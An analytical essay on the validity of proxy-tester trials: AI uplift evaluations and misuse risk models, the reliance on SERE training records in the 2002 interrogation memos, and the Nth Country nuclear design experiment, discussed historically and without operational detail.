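# How far tests with proxy testers and sandboxes support claims about real-world AI misuse

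## Why dangerous-capability tests use substitutes for real attackers

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their new models and publish some of the results in documents called model reports or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), describes the tests as a key component of the companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

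Some evaluations only put questions to the model. Others give the model to people and measure how much better they do with it than with the tools they already have. This gain is called uplift. The comparison is with a control group, whose members attempt the same task without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that definitions of uplift vary: researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks.

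The people in these trials are proxy testers, who take the place of real attackers because nobody can test real attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares biological trials that include one with 50 experts and 50 students, one with 57 novices (people with little or no training in the field), and two small laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. The use of proxies is older than AI. In SERE, the training that prepares US military personnel for capture, trainees take the place of prisoners.

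Someone planning a real attack has no reason to tell a researcher, and a researcher who knowingly gave that person a capable model would be helping with the plan. The researcher also couldn't let the trial finish, because the outcome of interest is the attack itself. McCaslin and colleagues accept high costs, legal constraints and safety risks as reasons for omitting human comparisons altogether, such as when a test would require making a prohibited substance.

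The law can also exclude harmless participants. In sample wording from the standard, a hypothetical evaluator gives up on recruiting experts because the questions fall under US export controls. Every participant would have to meet the legal definition of a "US person", and approval for the technical areas would take six to twelve months. Secrecy also limits what outsiders learn about the trials that do go ahead. Published details might help a malicious reader, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies withhold the sensitive parts from the public and show them to an independent third party.

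### From a test score to a claim about misuse

Suppose that participants with an AI model average seven points out of ten on some task and the control group averages five. An evaluator who concludes that the model made the participants more able has to assume that the points measure the ability. Concluding that it would make attackers more able also requires assuming that a similar gain would appear under the target conditions, meaning the people, setting, incentives and stakes that the claim is about. A claim about misuse is broader still, because it covers what attackers would do with that ability and how much damage would follow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot trial, treats an AI capability as neutral in itself and risky only through somebody's intentions and actions.

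A simple product keeps these steps apart:

$$\text{risk} = \text{number of attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows long practice in other industries by defining risk as the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. A trial with proxy testers bears only on the chance of success. In an invented example, 20 attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $10 million a year. If a model doubles the chance of success, which a good trial could detect, the expected loss rises to $20 million. If the model also tempts twice as many people to try, the expected loss rises to $40 million, but the trial's result would be the same. If nobody tries, the loss is zero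 whatever the trial finds.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly do not include this calculation. Murray and colleagues observe that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but none for the resulting risk. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, limits how often harm happens by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

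It is unclear how much factors other than an attack's chance of success matter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, built from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, current AI raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. These estimates are tentative, but if they are even roughly right, a test that measures only the chance of success misses a good part of what AI changes.

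Even the middle term depends on more than a trial can supply. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write the risk, before any allowance for safeguards, as

$$\text{risk} = a \times D \times \int p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who has put in time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to put in. Dangerous-capability evaluations inform *p(t)*. Experts on the threat have to estimate *a*, *D* and *f(t)*.

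The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 2% after two weeks of work and 20% after a year. The average chance is 3.8% if nine in ten attackers give up after two weeks and the rest continue for the year, but 11% if half of them continue. A trial in which paid volunteers stop on a fixed date doesn't measure how long real attackers would persist, so it can't show which average is closer to the truth. The formula also assumes the same number of attempts with or without the AI model, which is hard to reconcile with the cyber estimates above. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false and propose choosing cautious ones.

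Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through the steps from a hypothetical trial result to an annual probability. The model has six terms, from the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt to the deaths that would follow. Righetti lists uplift trials as possible evidence for two of them, success in a laboratory and success outside it by people who could succeed under a trial's ideal conditions. Estimates for the other four have to come from population data, expert judgement and the record of natural pandemics.

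The scenario supposes that AI enables an extra ten percentage points of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, and also helps them plan. On those assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the estimate with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Righetti takes the trial's finding as given, so the width of the range comes from uncertainty in the estimate's other inputs.

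### Validity, and four ways a test can differ from its target

A test has construct validity if its task and score capture the ability they are supposed to capture. Concluding that a learner can drive because she passed a multiple-choice exam on road signs would be an error of construct validity, since the exam only tests whether she knows the signs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two forms of this error that AI makes likely. The score may cover only the part of a task that the model makes easier, or the model may raise the score through fluent or lengthy writing. A trial with either fault can show that scores went up without giving any evidence that people became more capable.

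An effect found in a test has external validity if it also holds for other people, settings and times. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a medicine that lowers blood pressure in patients in Germany but may not do so in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes a standard textbook definition of external validity as whether the effect holds across changes in "persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes".

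That list can be adapted to tests with proxy testers as four kinds of difference: the people, the task, the setting and stakes, and the outcome measured. Each can raise or lower a result. In an invented example, a museum wants to know whether an AI model would help burglars defeat its alarm. It hires 60 engineering students, gives half of them the model, and leaves each student with a replica of the alarm for an afternoon. Twelve of the 30 students with the model silence the alarm, compared with six of the 30 without it, an uplift of 20 percentage points.

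| Difference | Why the uplift may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students have more practice with AI models than most burglars and get more out of them. | Students already know electronics; a burglar without that training would learn more from the model. |
| Task | The alarm is one step of a burglary, and the model may be useless for the others. | Students must attack the alarm; a burglar could choose another way in, where the model helps more. |
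| Setting and stakes | A student can try every suggestion; for a burglar, one bad suggestion may mean arrest. | Students stop after an afternoon; a burglar could work with the model for months. |
| Outcome measured | If judges grade written plans, a fluent plan earns points for steps that would fail. | If only a silenced alarm counts, the trial misses people whom the model brought close. |

An evaluator therefore has to argue for the direction of bias in each case, because the artificiality of a test doesn't establish it. Several biases may also operate together, and the evaluator can't tell from the trial which is larger. Even a difference that affects both groups alike can matter. If fear of arrest halved the success rate with and without the model, the museum's uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 10, while the ratio between the groups would stay at two to one. Statisticians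 have formal methods for applying a result from one population to another, but these require information about how the two populations differ, and information about attackers is scarce.

### What the people who run the trials report

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how these problems arise in practice. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which examined whether AI systems could enable worst-case misuse; others dealt with subjects such as software engineering and medicine. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the model. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner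 organisations, social media or direct approaches. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so the interviews cover some work that outsiders cannot read.

The sample is narrow. The researchers approached 53 people, many recommended by earlier interviewees. Of the 16 who took part, 14 worked at US institutions, one worked at an AI company, and ten had experience of only one uplift study. Later interviews raised few new themes, which suggests that the list of problems is fairly complete for this group, though people who recommend one another may share blind spots. The interviews provide professional judgement about where trials go wrong, but they don't measure how large the errors are.

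The practitioners said that in many safety studies, the people of greatest interest cannot be recruited at all. The students, professionals and domain experts who replace them have systematically different motives, incentives and constraints. Researchers can also need substitutes for purely financial reasons. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. A researcher with a larger budget could hire some lawyers and check whether the findings hold for them, but could not recruit a sample of attackers at any price.

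Several of them worried about whether the task was realistic. One, describing a cybersecurity study, doubted that the laboratory environment was realistic enough and added, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" This objection applies to a test whose designers cannot say whether they have made the task easier or harder. It goes too far as a general rule, because an unrealistic task can still be informative when the direction of its bias is known. If people with a model fail at a version that is easier in every relevant way, they are unlikely to succeed at the full task.

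A related complaint is that researchers pick one route to harm and close off the others to make a study possible. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on the chosen route does not rule out uplift on the rest. Even on the tested route, a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between the groups, does not show that there is no difference, and a trial with ten participants could easily miss a large one.

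Making tests more realistic also creates problems. Strong rewards make participants try harder, as an attacker might, but Paskov and colleagues note that they also give the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using an AI model. Cheating is far easier here than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. If the model helps, cheating shrinks the measured gap between the groups.

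People's skill with AI also changes quickly. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, because that person would not know how to work with it. After six months of practice, the same person might succeed. Researchers can screen participants for experience or train them beforehand, but they then have to decide whether the trial should represent today's level of skill or a later one.

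Another practitioner said that studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, once they had become much better at it. A trial measures people's current skill, but a decision about release often depends on their later skill, especially when a company publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) and cannot take them back.

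## Military resistance training as evidence about interrogation

In 2002, US government lawyers used the record of a military training course to predict how a prisoner would respond to coercive interrogation. The trainees stood in for the prisoner, and their instructors came to stand in for experienced interrogators. The CIA then used the coercive techniques on detainees, and several official bodies later investigated what the government had relied on. Their reports let readers follow the reasoning from proxy to target step by step.

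### The training and its safeguards

SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape) began after the Korean War as training for pilots. *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, describes a mock prison camp where instructors subject trainees to a milder form of the abuse American prisoners suffered in earlier wars. The methods include isolation, sleep deprivation and confinement in cramped spaces, and are based on those used by German, Japanese, Korean, Chinese and North Vietnamese forces. Trainees who have experienced such treatment in a controlled form should cope better if an enemy captures them.

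Unlike captives, trainees consent to the course and know that it will end and that the instructors are on their side. Medical and psychological staff screen them beforehand and monitor them during the exercise, and a trainee who cannot go on can stop it with an agreed phrase.

A SERE manual from May 2002 requires instructors to prevent "learned helplessness", a passive and depressed condition in which a person believes that resistance is futile. When a student becomes too frustrated and resists poorly, the instructor has to back off for a while and have a colleague monitor the student.

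These safeguards make the course's safety record hard to interpret. If few trainees are harmed, the methods may be fairly harmless, or the staff may have caught trouble early. The record cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody ran the course without safeguards for comparison.

### From trainees to detainees

In March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be one of al-Qaeda's most senior members. It asked the Justice Department whether ten interrogation techniques would violate the federal law against torture. The techniques included sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which makes a restrained person feel that he is drowning. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), a memo dated 1 August, concluded that none of the ten would violate the law.

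The law defines severe mental pain as prolonged mental harm resulting from certain acts, including a threat of imminent death. The lawyers accepted that waterboarding was such a threat, but they had separately decided that it caused no severe physical pain. Its legality therefore depended on a prediction about whether any mental harm would be "prolonged", which they took to mean lasting months or years.

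The lawyers turned to SERE, the military's resistance training, for evidence. Of the 26,829 students who went through the Air Force's course from 1992 to 2001, 4.3% had contact with psychology services. The school removed 3.2% of those for psychological reasons, which is about 37 people, or 0.14% of all students. One SERE official said he had trained 10,000 students in three and a half years and only two had dropped out after the techniques were used. Another, with ten years' experience, knew of only one adverse reaction, which had passed within two hours. The lawyers concluded that lasting harm to Abu Zubaydah was "highly improbable".

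The 0.14% is the share of students removed from the course, not the share who developed lasting symptoms. A student who leaves after one bad night may recover within days, while another who finishes may have nightmares for years. If one graduate in fifty, more than 500 people in all, had developed lasting symptoms after going home, the removal rate would still be 0.14%.

The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in the memo that the Air Force did not survey its former students. The official who vouched for the course relied on debriefings at the end of the training and on the small number of complaints. He knew of one letter about long-term effects, from a man who had trained more than twenty years earlier, and found it impossible to attribute the man's symptoms to the course. He may well have been right, but without a follow-up of other students, he would have had the same difficulty with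 almost any former student who reported symptoms.

If the Air Force had examined all 26,829 students some years later and found no lasting harm, a standard calculation would put the true rate among trainees below about one in 9,000, with 95% confidence. It did no such study, so the size of the group adds very little evidence that lasting harm was rare. The debriefings and the lack of complaints suggest only that severe, lasting harm was not so common that the staff would almost certainly have noticed it.

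The Air Force figures also left out waterboarding, the technique for which the prediction mattered most. For that technique, the lawyers relied on the Navy, which still used it in training, and on psychologists who had encountered no significant long-term effects there. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) cites people who knew the training programme well as saying that instructors demonstrated waterboarding on only a very small number of students in each class. The military therefore had less experience with it than the number of graduates suggests.

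Accounts also differed on why the other services had stopped using the technique. The CIA told the lawyers that the services had stopped because it was too successful at producing cooperation, and not because of worries about harm. The Inspector General's informants said the reason was its dramatic effect on the students. Both accounts could be true, but the second would have given the lawyers a reason to ask for better data.

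#### What the CIA and the training psychologists knew

According to the Office of Professional Responsibility, the CIA faxed the lawyers a warning about this inference on 24 July 2002, a week before the memo. The agency cautioned that psychologists' conclusions about volunteer trainees would not necessarily apply to a man whom interrogators forced through the techniques and led to believe that this was "the future course of the remainder of his life". The lawyers did not address the warning in their memo.

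In the same month, Jerald Ogrisseg, former chief of psychology services for the training group that ran the Air Force survival school, wrote a memo on the psychological effects of the training. He later testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing *The Origins of Aggressive Interrogation Techniques* (2008) that he had written about students and that his conclusions did not apply to detainees.

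The differences went well beyond consent:

| | In training | In the CIA's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected end | Trainees know that the course will finish. | Interrogators would make the prisoner believe that the treatment would go on for life. |
| Learned helplessness | Instructors have to prevent it. | Interrogators set out to produce it. |
| Sleep deprivation | Up to 48 hours | Up to 11 days under the plan |
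| Waterboarding | A demonstration on a few students in a class | 83 applications to Abu Zubaydah |

Sleep deprivation in interrogation could last more than five times as long as in SERE training. To justify the longer period, the lawyers cited research from outside SERE on longer periods without sleep, including the case of one person who stayed awake for eleven days and felt almost normal after a night's rest. A single case cannot show that a harm is rare, and the training record itself did not support the longer period.

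The CIA programme used the same techniques as SERE, but to produce the helplessness that SERE was meant to prevent. CIA lawyers explained in April 2002 that the interrogation plan relied on the prisoner coming to see resistance as futile. In response to the worry about lasting damage, they cited an expert who had concluded that learned helplessness causes no permanent change in personality and that people recover fully once the conditions that produced it end. That may be true, but SERE could provide no evidence for it, because its instructors had orders to step in before a student reached learned helplessness.

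The CIA's waterboarding also differed from the technique the lawyers had assessed. The Inspector General's staff watched the CIA's videotapes and found that interrogators obstructed the prisoner's breathing differently and used much more water. One of the psychologists who conducted the interrogations acknowledged the change and explained that the CIA's version was "for real".

Most of the 83 applications lasted less than ten seconds, shorter than the 20 to 40 seconds described in the memo. But the CIA had told the lawyers that it would not repeat any technique substantially. Officials later told the Attorney General that interrogators had waterboarded another detainee 119 times. In July 2003, the Justice Department agreed orally that certain departures from the original description were not significant for its legal opinions.

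The CIA's medical office was harsher. It told the Inspector General that it had not been consulted in the initial analysis, and that the SERE experience of waterboarding was so different from the CIA's use that it was "almost irrelevant". It saw no prior reason to believe that waterboarding with the frequency and intensity the CIA used was either effective or medically safe. The office was speaking in hindsight, and because it had been left out, it had a motive to distance itself from the decision. But its point about frequency and intensity is consistent with what the Inspector General's staff found on the tapes.

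#### Which way the training record was biased

Most of the differences between resistance training and interrogation bias the result in the same direction, whereas each difference between students and burglars in the invented museum trial could bias it either way. Consent, a known end, shorter exposure and instructors who intervene should all make training less harmful than interrogation, and counting only the students who left early misses any harm that appears afterwards. The rate of harm among students is therefore at best a lower limit for the rate among detainees. Lasting harm to many students could have supported a warning about interrogation, but a low rate could not show that interrogation is safe.

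The people themselves are the one exception. Service members who pass a screening are healthier than average, so their record would understate the risk to other people. The lawyers argued that Abu Zubaydah was healthy too, citing a CIA assessment that described him as "remarkably resilient" and found no history of mental illness. If the assessment was accurate, he may have been as robust as a typical trainee. But his robustness could not make up for the differences in treatment, and the assessment came from the agency that wanted to use the techniques.

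The psychological profile described only one man, Abu Zubaydah. The CIA's lawyers later drew up a document that, by their account, recorded the Justice Department's agreement that the memo's reasoning extended to other detainees and other conditions. The profile was not evidence of another prisoner's resilience, so this extension removed the only part of the argument that had dealt with the difference between trainees and prisoners.

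### The defence of the memo

The lawyers were answering a legal question, and a scientific forecast was only part of what they needed. The law on torture requires a specific intent to inflict severe pain or suffering. The Office of Legal Counsel read this to mean that an interrogator who honestly believed no prolonged harm would follow lacked that intent, even if his belief was unreasonable. John Yoo, one of the lawyers who worked on the advice, had written to the CIA in July 2002 that an interrogator could establish good faith by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts or using evidence from past experience. The SERE record was past experience, and for this purpose it only had to support a sincere belief.

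Better evidence was also hard to find. The CIA had reviewed the literature and found no empirical data on any of the techniques except sleep deprivation. SERE training had exposed thousands of people to most of the others, so ignoring that experience would have been odd.

These points are reasonable, but they don't justify the prediction. The evidence was weak even if nothing else was available, and the lawyers could have written that nobody knew whether the harm would last. The CIA's claim of good faith is also harder to accept because the agency had sent a fax warning about the evidence for its stated belief. The fax didn't show that harm would follow, but it showed that someone at the CIA understood why the trainees' experience might not be enough to tell.

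Another comparison group was the American prisoners whose treatment by enemy forces was the source of SERE's methods. They had not consented and had not known when they would be released. Many had also suffered hunger, injury and years of captivity, so their later health would probably overstate the harm from a few weeks of interrogation. But because the trainees' experience was milder than the interrogations being assessed and the prisoners' was harsher, the two groups together could have given the lawyers a range for the harm, rather than only the low end they got from the trainees.

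The Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that the memo was not thorough, objective and candid legal advice. It objected that the lawyers had relied almost exclusively on the SERE record and left out the fax and the rule against learned helplessness. It also faulted them for ignoring legal history, including the convictions of Japanese soldiers after the Second World War for using water torture on prisoners.

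Jay Bybee, who signed the memo, replied that he had acted as a reviewer and could reasonably rely on an experienced staff. He added that the CIA had never told him the US military had condemned the technique as torture. Yoo has defended his work at length since leaving the department.

The Office found that both men had committed professional misconduct. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official at the Justice Department, declined to adopt that finding, although he thought both had shown poor judgment. Margolis was deciding whether the lawyers had breached their professional duties, so his decision does not bear on whether results from volunteers in a training course can predict lasting harm to a prisoner.

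By then the department had replaced the 2002 memo. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who was then running the Office of Legal Counsel, signed new opinions that acknowledged substantial differences between SERE and the CIA's interrogations. Parts of the opinions still cited SERE data to support the techniques. The Office of Professional Responsibility considered this argument strained, because the CIA itself had pointed out the differences, but did not find that the opinions' faults amounted to misconduct.

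Bradbury admitted the difference but did not correct for it. To keep using the trainees' results, he would have needed an estimate of how much worse the same technique is for a person who can't stop it, and no such estimate existed. A careful list of limitations can give the impression that an author has dealt with them even when the list has not changed the conclusion.

The 2005 opinions also used SERE as a sign that the CIA's methods were consistent with the executive branch's traditions. The reasoning was that a government can hardly consider a practice unacceptable if it does the same thing to its own troops. This argument doesn't predict harm, but consent matters even more to it, because consent is often what makes a practice acceptable. Boxers agree to be punched, so the legality of boxing is no defence for a guard who punches a prisoner.

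When the government released the memos in April 2009, the Los Angeles Times' *Damage from CIA tactics is disputed* (2009) reported that some doctors and psychologists rejected the claim that the techniques caused no lasting mental harm. One of them, Nina Thomas of New York University, disagreed "wholeheartedly". These clinical opinions are a reason to doubt the prediction, but they cannot replace the missing follow-up because they do not give a rate of harm for trainees or for detainees.

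### From trainers to interrogators

A SERE trainee is a proxy subject, someone whose responses an evaluator observes to infer how someone else would respond. Volunteers who take the place of the targets of AI persuasion are also proxy subjects. A SERE instructor whom officials consult about interrogation is a proxy expert, whose judgement or skill replaces that of a person with experience of the real task. A proxy subject misleads if the target would respond differently, while a proxy expert misleads if he has never been able to check whether his judgements about the real task were right.

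The Inspector General recounts that the CIA's experienced interrogators left or moved to other jobs after the Vietnam War. With few experts of its own, the agency asked a psychologist with experience of Air Force SERE training in late 2001 to write a paper on how al-Qaeda members resisted interrogation. He wrote it with a Defense Department psychologist who also had a SERE background, and the two then drew up a list of aggressive techniques for the CIA to use. The paper was close to what SERE staff know, since they teach resistance, but choosing the techniques required knowing how to get accurate information from an enemy, which the course does not teach.

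The armed forces also drew on resistance training for interrogation. *The Origins of Aggressive Interrogation Techniques* (Senator Carl Levin, 2008) describes how SERE instructors trained Guantanamo Bay staff in September 2002, although none of the instructors was a trained interrogator.

Steven Kleinman, an Air Force colonel with a background in intelligence, saw this firsthand. CBS News reported that he led a small team from the agency that runs SERE to Iraq in September 2003 to help special forces question resistant detainees. In the National Security Archive interview *Colonel Steven Kleinman* (2007), he blamed time pressure. Commanders wanted answers immediately, and young interrogators were doing their best but lacked the skills they needed. SERE instructors were available, and to an outsider they seemed to do the same job.

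Resistance training only superficially resembles real interrogation. An instructor questions Americans in English, in a scenario the school designed, and he succeeds if the students learn to resist. An interrogator may have to question someone from another culture through an interpreter. He doesn't know what the prisoner knows, so he has to judge which answers are true, and he may not learn for months whether he was right. An instructor can run hundreds of exercises without practising that judgment.

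According to the 2002 memo, an official told the CIA that waterboarding was almost 100% effective in producing cooperation among trainees. He had watched it ten to twelve times in Navy training, and the student cooperated each time. If this is accurate, it shows that the technique makes people comply. But the CIA wanted true information about planned attacks, and a person desperate for something to stop may comply by making things up. In the Korean War, Chinese interrogators obtained false confessions with some of the methods that SERE draws on.

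Students also have less to lose by cooperating than prisoners do. A student who cooperates ends an unpleasant exercise, while a committed member of al-Qaeda would be betraying his allies. The CIA itself assessed that Abu Zubaydah might be willing to die to protect his most important information. The success rate among students therefore likely overestimates the rate among prisoners, even if success means only cooperation.

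SERE experts disagreed about using extreme pressure in interrogations. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2009 on a document that the agency in charge of SERE had attached to its memoranda of July 2002. The document cautioned against relying on extreme pressure to get reliable information. Its reasoning contrasted sharply with the arguments of some current and former SERE psychologists at the time, including James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, whose company later advised the CIA on interrogations. Officials who heard only from these psychologists could easily have mistaken their view for the field's settled judgement. The CIA's medical office told the Inspector General that the SERE psychologists' expertise on waterboarding had probably been misrepresented.

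Yet the CIA had access to real interrogators. According to accounts cited by the Office of Professional Responsibility, two experienced FBI agents questioned Abu Zubaydah first and tried to build a relationship with him. He identified a photograph of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the September 11 attacks. When the CIA's team arrived, it judged that he was holding back and moved to harsher methods. By the FBI's account, he then became uncooperative. The CIA's officers were convinced that only harsh techniques would reveal more.

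This case was not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because there was only one prisoner, the methods were used one after the other, and each agency judged its own success. It does show that the government had people with direct experience of interrogation and chose to rely on others. An evaluator may have to accept a proxy when the real thing is unavailable, but the government did not have that excuse.

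The programme also did not produce the evidence needed to test the trainers' advice. The Inspector General accepted that the detention programme as a whole had yielded intelligence that helped to identify and capture other terrorists, but found only limited data on the effectiveness of individual techniques. The CIA had been using them for a short time and had not applied them to every important detainee. Interrogators also combined several techniques with ordinary questioning, so nobody could tell how much any one technique had contributed.

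The remaining evidence was anecdotal. One officer admitted to the Inspector General that he had staged a mock execution, which neither the Justice Department nor CIA headquarters had approved. He took the idea from SERE, where instructors show students things that look real but are not, and he thought it had failed because the detainee could see through it. In another account of a staged execution, the detainee talked freely afterwards. Neither account indicates whether what the detainee said was true.

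### A narrower use of the same trainees

SERE trainees can still be useful research subjects. In 2004 the psychiatrist Charles Morgan and colleagues published a study of eyewitness memory in 509 service members at a military survival school. After about twelve hours in the mock prison camp, each trainee went through two 40-minute interrogations by different people, a high-stress one with physical confrontation and a low-stress one without it. A day after the trainees were released, the researchers asked them to identify the interrogators from a live line-up or from photographs. With each method, fewer than half identified the interrogator from the high-stress session, while more than half identified the one from the low-stress session.

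This study avoids the main faults of the 2002 argument. It measured its outcome directly, by testing whether people could recognise a face, instead of inferring it from how many students left the course. It also had a comparison, since every participant experienced both levels of stress. And it made only the modest claim that people can forget the face of someone who threatened them at close range for more than half an hour. Many people assume this is impossible, but several hundred healthy adults did forget, which is enough to refute that assumption whatever the differences between a trainee and a crime victim.

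The safeguards also weaken the evidence less here. If trainees who know they are safe still misidentify their interrogator, the mistake does not require a real fear of death. A victim in real danger would plausibly do no better, although the study did not test that.

A lawyer could use the study to argue that a frightened witness who had a long, clear view of an attacker can still be wrong, but she would need evidence from actual crimes to say how often such witnesses are wrong. She should not use the study's error rates for this, because trainees are mostly young and fit, they had gone without food and sleep before the interrogations, and a robbery may last 30 seconds instead of 40 minutes. One interrogator's face may also be easier to remember than the other's.

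## Scientists asked to imitate a weapons programme

Between 1960 and 2000, the US government twice asked its own people to find out how easily outsiders could make a weapon of mass destruction. In the Nth Country Experiment (1964–1967), three young physicists designed a nuclear weapon on paper from published sources. In Project BACUS (around 1999–2000), a defence agency built a small plant from commercial equipment and produced harmless bacteria in it. Officials and journalists later cited both exercises as evidence about small states and terrorist groups.

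The lawyers who used the SERE record needed a rate of harm that would carry over from trainees to a prisoner. By contrast, a scientist who completes a task proves only that at least one team, however unusual, can do it. One success is weak evidence of how likely another group would be to succeed. By a standard calculation, a single success in a single attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5% among teams of exactly the same kind.

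### Three physicists at Livermore

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and US analysts expected more to follow. They called this the Nth country problem because nobody knew how many there would be. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, thinks the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California probably saw it as useful because of these concerns. The laboratory's reasons for running it are still unclear.

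A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to produce the nuclear material and design the device. The experiment dealt only with design. According to the operating rules in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, the purpose was to learn whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The explosion had to be large enough to matter in a small nation's foreign relations, but nobody gave the designers a target yield.

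David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army research associate who also had a new doctorate, joined full-time in March 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never regularly attended a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken one for a single semester. At his interview at the laboratory, Selden tried hard to show what he knew about the subject, and until he heard about the experiment he didn't understand why the interviewer didn't mind how little it was.

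The physicists could use any unclassified source. They could also ask a committee for calculations or experiments, which laboratory staff carried out or simulated using only the open literature. The staff answered only what the physicists asked. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

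The physicists communicated with the committee only in writing, so that nobody could give hints through facial expressions. This left a complete record but slowed the work. The physicists spent a lot of time wording their requests, and early on they postponed or dropped some questions because they didn't want to look foolish.

Dobson and Selden also kept a list of possible leaks. One was an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk. They never asked what it was, but they speculated about it, and they admitted they probably wouldn't have if they had seen it outside the laboratory. A team working elsewhere would not have had such clues. But the physicists were deliberately trying to avoid them, and they expected a real country to find out far more about Livermore than they had.

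### What the laboratory made of the design

The physicists submitted a complete report in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on the report and other documentation. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which nothing exploded and the staff told the designers to assume their device had been tested.

The designers believed their weapon was credible without a real test. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the design with computer codes the designers did not have, and their results disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. They thought the designers' confidence in the expected size of the explosion was unwarranted. Before releasing the report, government censors removed most of the review, along with its main conclusions.

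Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objects to citing the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone but the experiment's three designers expected the device to work as planned. American and Soviet designers had gained confidence in their calculations from thousands of test explosions, and these three newcomers had none to learn from. Wellerstein suspects their device would have produced a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch.

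Other records are evidence against the strongest form of this doubt. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who coordinated the laboratory's side of the experiment, told officials in the briefing printed in the 1969 report that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice called the result a workable design. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

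These three statements all seem to come from one judgement by Livermore's staff, so they don't independently confirm each other. But few people were better qualified to make it. A trained team probably can design a nuclear weapon without secret information, though it is uncertain how well this team's design would have worked.

### From a design to a weapon

The popular version of the result is much stronger. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes three post-docs "with no nuclear knowledge" who could design a working atom bomb. The three lacked weapons experience, but they were not ordinary beginners. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory selected its researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of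 Americans with physics doctorates.

They also had salaries, access to the laboratory's computers and no reason to fear arrest. Under the operating rules, they were to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the exercise left out manufacturing and procurement. Wellerstein considers designing a bomb on paper trivial compared with producing the material and assembling the device without dying. An appendix to the summary report put the typical cost of facilities to produce the material at $60 million, with running costs of about $10 million a year, including salaries for several hundred people.

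Suppose a group has a 10% chance of obtaining the material and, given a sound design, a 30% chance of turning it into a working device. If the group is certain to produce a sound design, its overall chance of building a working device is 3%. If it has a 50% chance of producing one, the overall chance is 1.5%. The Livermore result might help an analyst choose between these two figures, but it provides no evidence for the 10% or the 30%. The designers wrote that assessing how hard it would be for a country to develop nuclear explosives was outside the scope of their work.

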